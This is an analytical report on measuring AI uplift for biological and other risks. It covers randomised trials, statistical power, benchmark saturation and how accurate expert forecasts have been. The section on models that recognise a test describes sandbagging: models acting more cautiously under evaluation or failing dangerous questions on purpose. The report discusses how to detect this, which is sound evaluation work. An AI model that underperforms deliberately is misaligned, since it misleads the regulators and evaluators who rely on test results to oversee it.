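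Success in a simulation shows that the model can complete a task with several steps, but how well it predicts real-world success depends on what the simulation leaves out. A practice network can run the same software as a real one, so a simulated break-in may be realistic except that nobody is defending the network. A simulated biology task has no contaminated samples and requires no manual skill, and the regulator has to judge how much these omissions matter.

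Red-teaming can show what a model is able to do. If a virologist gets a correct plan for a dangerous step from a model in an afternoon, the model can supply one, even if other testers fail to get it. The virologist's failure wouldn't show that the model can't, because a more patient person might still succeed. A success also doesn't show how often ordinary users would get such a plan, or whether they would have done as well with a search engine.

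Red-teaming alone is a poor basis for deciding whether a model helps people in general, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They describe an early study by RAND, a research institute, that added a comparison group. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time). The models dated from the summer of 2023.

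### Trials on computers and on paper

A randomised uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. The organisers randomly choose who gets the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if the difference is too large for chance to explain, the model probably caused it. The regulator still has to judge whether the participants and the task resemble real criminals and crimes, and to estimate every later step between the help and the harm.

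*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each did the coding tasks under one of these two conditions.

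Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with the models, with a 95% interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Accuracy without the models was about 5%, which is odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of roughly 18%. With the models, novices got about three and a half times as many answers right, but still got more than four in five wrong.

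On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them. Experts without models scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for three other tests, and the novices with models also beat the experts on two of them.

Novices gained nothing from the models on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, where they scored 58.2% without the models and 53.4% with them. The organisers had given everyone the scientific paper that the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why the models made no difference. If so, the measured uplift depended heavily on what resources the people without a model had.

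Anthropic's 2026 trial used 33 PhD-level biologists instead of novices. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks for their written laboratory plans, against 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The relative gain was smaller than the novices' gain in the computer-based trial, but it may matter more because a trained biologist has fewer remaining obstacles.

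In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues published a pre-release trial of one of Amazon's models. The 527 participants had little or no training in the relevant science and wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, others had only the internet, and a third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

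Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that "material uplift" required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then changed the model's training and its filters, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The specialists had rated at least some of the model's instructions as expert-level in all four fields, so the trial shows that a model can have expert-level ability without giving material uplift.

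Anyone can check whether the results meet this test, but the test relies heavily on expert judgement. Nobody could carry out the plans, so the scores for their chance of success are specialists' opinions. The 10% rule also works badly for unlikely events. A rise in the estimated chance of success from 1% to 9% would mean nine times as many successful attacks but would fail the test, while a rise from 50% to 60% could pass.

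### The Active Site laboratory trial

In a study by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in four-hour sessions on weekdays for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

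The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

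The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models completed all three, compared with five people without access.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
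| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The cell-growing task came closest (p = 0.059), and people with the models finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with the models succeeded at this task, against 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out people who dropped out can make the two groups less alike, and when researchers test several outcomes, one may well be significant by chance.

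Success rates also leave out the progress of people who nearly finished a task. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final step of assembling DNA, a larger share of people completed it in the group with models. From their statistical analysis, they estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

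They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability to each possible size of effect. They estimated that language models increase success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that language models help at all was 85.5%. The researchers added this analysis afterwards because so few people had completed the tasks. The 1.42 applies to a single task, so a regulator could use it for one step of a risk model but not for a whole attack. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

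Even this careful trial involved judgement. After it ended, the researchers cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original, because they had supplied too little material for the original mark to be fair. They did this before they knew which participants had used the models, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

### What the null result can rule out

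Whether 5.2% against 6.6% is proof that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no useful help depends on the trial's *power*. Power is the chance that the trial would produce a significant result if the models had an effect of a given size.

Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks. On the test that Hong and colleagues used, the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 people in the other group had completed them. If the models had truly doubled the success rate, we would expect only about ten to do so.

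A full calculation also allows for luck in the internet group. Suppose the true success rate triples from 6.6% without the models to 19.8% with them, an expected gap of 13.2 percentage points. With 76 people in each group, the observed gap has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points and must exceed about 9.0 points to be statistically significant. That cut-off is 0.77 standard deviations below the expected gap, so the trial would detect the tripling about 78% of the time. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

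The same formula gives the trial's power for other effects:

| True effect of the models | Success rate with models | Chance of a significant result | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42-fold | 9.4% | 15% | about 1,200 |
| Doubling | 13.2% | 39% | about 250 |
| Tripling | 19.8% | 78% | about 80 |
| Quadrupling | 26.4% | 96% | about 40 |

Hong and colleagues similarly put the power at 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 17.5%. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and at those rates 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks were much harder than either the researchers or the specialists who forecast the result had expected.

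The trial is therefore good evidence against a quadrupling but poor evidence against a doubling. A doubling could easily be material, since it would double the total in a risk model if nothing else changed.

To rule out a dangerous effect, a study must show with enough confidence that the effect is absent, not just fail to find it. A regulator can check this by deciding in advance how large an increase it would tolerate, then seeing whether the upper end of the interval falls below that figure. The upper end is 2.62 for both the core tasks and the pooled estimate for a typical task. The trial therefore offers reasonable assurance to a regulator that would tolerate a threefold increase in novices' success, but it can't settle the matter for one that would tolerate at most a 50% increase, even with a p-value of 0.759.

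### Why the trials point in different directions

The computer-based trial and the laboratory trial used models of about the same age. With these models, novices got more than three times as many answers right in the computer-based trial but were no more likely to complete the core laboratory work. The tasks partly explain the difference. A model can supply the whole answer to a written question, leaving the participant only to recognise it and copy it out, but in a laboratory the participant still has to carry out the model's advice. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle a sample. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind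 and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The models also gave bad advice. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Assembling DNA starts with choosing the right components, which requires no manual skill. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several components, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong components and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

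So the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, and a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, compared with 14 in the internet group. This estimate is generous, since the 29 who did choose correctly may also have been the most capable, but it suggests that a repeat with newer models could have a very different result.

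Differences in scoring also explain some of the disagreement. The laboratory trial's main outcome gave no credit for partial success, so someone who completed two core tasks and narrowly failed the third counted the same as someone who gave up in the first week. The computer-based trial scored each question separately, so help with one question could raise a participant's score even if they couldn't answer the next.

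Unlike novices, the biologists in Anthropic's trial could ask precise questions and reject wrong answers, but they also only wrote plans. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of whether models help trained biologists with physical laboratory work, although they may be the first people AI makes dangerous. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

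These results concern different steps in a risk model, so they conflict only if a regulator treats each one as an estimate of the danger of AI in biology. The computer-based trial is relevant to finding and interpreting information, the Active Site trial to novices' work at the bench, and Anthropic's trial to planning by trained people. Someone still has to judge how much each step limits a real attacker.

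### Incident records

Only incident records measure the harm itself, but they seldom show what caused it. If fraud rises after a company releases a model, the model may be the cause, or victims may be reporting more cases, or a new criminal market may have opened. The regulator still has to estimate how much fraud would have occurred without the model. For a common crime, there may be enough cases to compare people who had access to the model with people who did not.

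Counting disasters won't show whether AI has changed the risk of rare ones. If the chance of a certain catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is about 90%. If AI doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the chance of getting through ten years is still about 82%, so a decade without a disaster is almost no evidence about whether the risk has doubled.

Old incidents can still help to set thresholds. Gupta and colleagues used records of past chemical, biological and radiological attacks to calculate how often attackers had delivered a weapon and how often they had caused mass casualties. They then compared these rates with the estimated chances of success for the plans in their trial. The radiological plans had a better estimated chance than past attackers on both measures, and the chemical plans only on mass casualties. The comparison depends on the records being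 complete, but they would not include plots abandoned before anyone noticed them.

### Saturated tests

A test is *saturated* when models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe from dangerous levels of ability. Until about 2025, biology benchmarks were a convenient way for developers to rule out danger, because a model with less knowledge than an expert was unlikely to replace one. METR notes that this argument stopped working once models outperformed experts on most of the benchmarks. A high score on a saturated test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, as the Active Site trial shows. But if the old model scores 96% and the new one 97%, the regulator can't tell whether their abilities are nearly the same or far apart.

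Harder tests take a lot of skilled work to make. METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, which was becoming too short for the newest models. By November 2026, METR was reporting results of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. If a tester wants two specialists to attempt 50 tasks that each take 32 hours, for comparison, they need 3,200 hours of skilled work before they test a single model.

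Long tasks are also harder to score. A program either passes its checks or fails them, but specialists may disagree about whether a month-long research project was any good. As models improve and are tested on longer tasks, measurement relies more on expert judgement.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common. A model that behaves more cautiously in tests, or does worse on them on purpose, will look safer than it is. Researchers have trained models to fail questions on dangerous subjects while doing as well as before on everything else. It is much harder to find out whether a model has started doing this without anyone intending it, because deliberate failure and real ignorance produce the same low score.

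This problem weakens low scores much more than high ones, since a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks. Developers can partly check for it by comparing a model's performance on dangerous tasks with its performance on harmless ones that need the same skills. If a model plans harmless virus experiments well but fails at closely related dangerous ones, the developer should be able to explain why. The reason may be innocent, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Trials with people may be less vulnerable because their conversations look more like ordinary use, though a long series of questions about the same few tasks might still reveal the trial's purpose to the model.

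### Participants who are unlike attackers

A low result can also mean that people didn't use a model to its full ability. Evaluators call drawing out that ability *elicitation*. On one molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. The novices would have done better to submit the model's answers unchanged. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. However, participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells. METR adds that other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial at release could underestimate the help that people eventually get.

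Trial participants also work under different conditions from criminals, some easier and some harder. The Active Site volunteers had a free laboratory, all the materials they needed and nothing to hide, which should have raised their success rate. But they could work for only four hours a day, could not study at home or ask another person for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. Because these conditions applied to both groups, their effects may partly cancel out in the comparison. They would not cancel out if a model helped criminals most with buying materials or setting up a laboratory, because the trial left out both.

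Safeguards complicate the comparison further. The Active Site trial measured models without their safety filters, so its result is more relevant to a model that anyone can download and alter than to a well-guarded online service. Filters may make little difference, however, since 89.6% of the participants with models in the computer-based trial gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

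### Results that arrive late

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. According to METR, developers launched four new leading models during the trial. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026, so regulators at the end of that year were still relying on a laboratory result for models well over a year old.

The result for novices using only the internet will go out of date more slowly than the rest. Specialists had disagreed about what these novices could do, and the trial provided a figure of 6.6% for the core tasks. Researchers can use this figure to plan how many people to recruit for a later trial, and regulators can use it as a starting point for the baseline.

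METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use for each release. A dangerous model might be in use for several months between trials, so METR limits the proposal to models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although the laboratory work took only eight weeks. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. An agency that wanted results before a 90-day order expired would need a laboratory, ethics approval and trained staff in place before the emergency began.

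## How accurate have experts been about AI?

When no trial will be ready in time, a regulator has to ask specialists to predict what one would find. How much to rely on their predictions depends partly on how accurate specialists' past forecasts have been. Since 2022, researchers have recorded experts' numerical, dated forecasts about AI, and many can now be checked. Most of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which usually puts the same questions to specialists and to *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

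### When would models match the virologists?

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute also asked for *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities that assume some other event or test result occurs. In one of these, the experts assumed that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of laboratory problems on which a model had outscored most individual experts, and the median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

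Most participants thought models would not match the team until after 2030. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped make the test, then worked with the institute to compare models with the virologists. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also met a second condition by giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. A government that timed its safeguards by these forecasts would have been about five years late.

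It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5% a year. Suppose one person held both of the median views. Their 0.3% has to be an average over the futures in which models match the team in time and the futures in which they don't:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the chance of the match and r is the risk without it. Since r can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. Someone who thinks the match is that unlikely may picture it as part of a world where AI has advanced quickly in every respect, and so may give a higher risk than the test score alone would justify. SecureBio also points out in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that the test covers standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, and does not measure hazard as such.

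A second group of forecasters gives another reason for doubt. After August 2025, when models had already matched the team, the institute asked 77 people for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was also 0.3%, although this definition is slightly broader than the first group's. They may not have heard about the test result, or they may have thought it mattered less than the first group had expected.

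### Forecasting the laboratory trial

The institute had recruited these 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) mainly to forecast the Active Site trial, in which novices tried to do virus-related laboratory work with or without language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

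The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices to complete the three core tasks with the internet alone, and 27% with both the internet and AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Chance could explain the first error, since 12% would have meant nine successes and there were five, but not the second, since the forecast implied about 21 successes and there were four.

Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small and none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the results don't show that laboratory experience makes people worse at forecasting. The difference closest to significance was between the virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for the group with models (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly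 resampled the answers, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest more than three-quarters of the time. The order is therefore probably real, but one trial isn't enough to establish it.

The ranking also depends on what the regulator wants to know. A risk model needs the ratio between the two success rates, which is the uplift. The virologists' medians imply that models would make novices 1.3 times as successful, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters and 2.25 times for the whole sample. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. The trial's own ratio was 0.79, so the virologists were the closest, though the trial's interval is wide enough to include all three estimates. The virologists' large mistake was expecting nearly a third of novices to succeed without a model.

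### Test scores since 2022

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, forecast threats to humanity and then spent months trying to change each other's minds. They also answered 172 short-term questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do at mathematics, exams and reading. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

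| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so a forecaster who missed those advances was bound to be wrong four times. It is therefore fairer to count the four errors as one large mistake about the pace of progress than as four separate mistakes. The superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four outcomes at about one in 32,000 if the outcomes had been independent, but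 because they were linked, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

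The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has collected forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month since the summer of 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports forecasts from 339 experts, who put a 60% chance on AI substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. An early success is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but most of the experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Fewer than a quarter of them expected models to have all but completed it by the end of 2030, and the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

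*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the source for both the 94% and the news of the September solution. It scores 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Todd was on the panel and had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Of the forecasts compared, the one expecting the slowest progress came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, roughly 28 years too late if the September solution holds up.

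Two of the panel's later forecasts proved wrong even sooner. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That meant solving five of only 15 problems. A reader commented that earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one, which makes the jump smaller than it looks. But the forecasts were for the best score by a single model, and that reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

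In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that models could complete 80% of the time, again measured by how long a skilled person needs. The best figure on April 20 was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that more than four-fifths of the rise the experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

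### Forecasters who came close

The main exception is a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most respondents heard about it through the site's newsletter or social media. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the actual results.

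| Test | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's reference score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

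Their forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Some of them answered after OpenAI's o3 results came out during the survey and raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. Even so, they did better than the tournament's participants had. They were forecasting only a year ahead and knew recent scores, but the panel's experts had the same advantages and still guessed too low. They may have done better than the panel just because they expected fast progress and 2025 was a fast year. If progress had stalled, the same expectation would have made their forecasts far too high.

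The forecasters made their largest error on hacking, the listed ability with the clearest route to harm, where their forecasts were 20 points too low. For anyone regulating cyber risk, this is the most important error in the table.

### Help with real work

Even with good forecasts of test scores, the regulator would still need to know how much the models help people. Apart from the Active Site trial, the best check on expert opinion about this is METR's 2025 trial with programmers. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine learning specialists 38%, and the developers themselves 24%.

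Developers in METR's trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, whereas specialists had expected them to take about 39% less time. Even afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. METR never thought that the slowdown would hold for all programmers. In a later note on how it had presented the trial, METR (2025) called people's poor judgement of their own speed a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

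METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

These figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One told METR they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, but thinks AI was probably helping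 developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The specialists who predicted a time saving of nearly 40% were wrong about the tools of early 2025. Their prediction may have been accurate for tools released a year or two later, but nobody has a good enough measurement to check.

Asking users how much AI helps them is not a substitute for measuring it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also recalled that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time, though among different people. METR staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

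### How far the pattern holds

These cases suggest that experts underestimate scores on tests and overestimate practical effects. The evidence for the two halves is unequal.

Four of the five groups clearly underestimated how quickly models would become more capable: the participants in the biorisk study, those in the tournament, the panel and the researchers surveyed in 2024. The fifth group, the 421 forecasters of 2025, was roughly right. This is a strong result, but the same institute ran three of the studies, and all of them cover the same few years of rapid progress. If progress slowed, experts who had learned to raise their forecasts could easily overestimate it. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies have already been mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

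The evidence that experts have overestimated AI's practical effects comes mainly from two randomised trials, the Active Site trial and METR's first. Both tested models from the first eight months of 2025, and the effect METR measured may since have reversed. The tournament offers some support from outside AI. Its participants expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and expected many times more machinery for capturing carbon dioxide from the air than was built. The forecasters of 2025 also overestimated public alarm. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

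Several results go the other way:

- The same 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year between them by the end of 2025. They were earning $30.4 billion.
- Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.
- Most of the panel's forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

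Todd adds that most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by now, and considers them right so far. But experts underestimated how many people would use AI and how much they would pay for it. They also overestimated how much it would help a person with a particular task, in the only two trials for which anyone collected their forecasts beforehand. "Practical effects" is therefore too broad a category for judging experts' accuracy.

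One apparent counter-example is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't rest on measurements of whether people do better with a model than without one. The 2025 forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" that year, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated uplift, and cites the institute's biorisk study as a similar finding. But OpenAI's rating is partly the company's own judgement, and the participants in the biorisk study underestimated a test score.

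The distinction matters because regulators ask about different steps between ability and harm. An agency deciding when it will need a new test or safeguard has to ask when models will gain an ability, and should expect experts to predict dates that are too late. An agency reviewing a finished model can measure its ability directly, so it needs experts more to estimate how much the model helps real people. The two precedents suggest that experts may overestimate this help, although two is very few and newer models may not fit the pattern. Experts underestimated revenue and use at work, which are the closest recorded measures of how many people will try something with a model. However, criminals may not adopt AI at the same rate as office workers.

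An expert who is asked only whether a model "raises the risk" has to work through all of these steps at once. If the expert underestimates one and overestimates another, the errors may or may not cancel out, and nobody who sees only the final answer can tell which happened.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

All of the forecasts so far had a definite outcome, a date and a source for settling them, but the wording of a question can still decide whether the forecaster was right. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as such a restriction because the models had already been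 released.

The same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included some questions that can be checked soon and others that may never be. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's total for 2026 will be a fair test of the general level of these forecasts, but it can't show whether the gap between them was right, because only one of those futures will happen. The panel's next survey, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median forecast that American users would want about $450 to give up AI chatbots for a month in 2026. An experiment could check that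 right away, but the forecasts of deaths from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV are for 2050.

Probabilities of catastrophe are even harder to check. The median expert on the panel put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If no such catastrophe happens, that outcome will be consistent with both figures. Similarly, if the event forecast in the biorisk study doesn't happen in 2028, that will barely favour 0.3% over 1.5%.

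Estimates can differ widely when events have not corrected them. Williams reports that the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from a pathogen by 2100 at 0.012%, while its biorisk experts put it at 1.01%, about 84 times higher. Only seven biorisk experts answered, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who already worked on existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side in such disagreements changed the other's views by much.

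Two surveys from mid-2026 show how much an estimate can depend on who is asked and what they are asked. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. In a study led from MIT, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and rated 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe in that study meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, and damage to democracy is a looser standard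 than a count of deaths, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But a regulator could cite either as what experts believe, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which was more accurate.

The institute found almost no correlation between tournament forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on any of the long-term risks, so trusting the most accurate forecasters would probably do little to settle disagreements about those risks. In the study of the laboratory trial, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median of 0.18% for a large outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the full group. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the full group, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

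## Why do experts err, and which ways of asking them help?

The forecasters who misjudged AI made mistakes that specialists make in every field where they must estimate quantities nobody has measured. Asking the question differently can reduce some of these mistakes, and asking different people can reduce others. A few arise from the subject itself, and AI causes more of these than most subjects do.

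### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence is the best-documented error. To test for it, analysts ask experts *seed questions*, whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. An expert has good *calibration* if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the true value about one time in ten.

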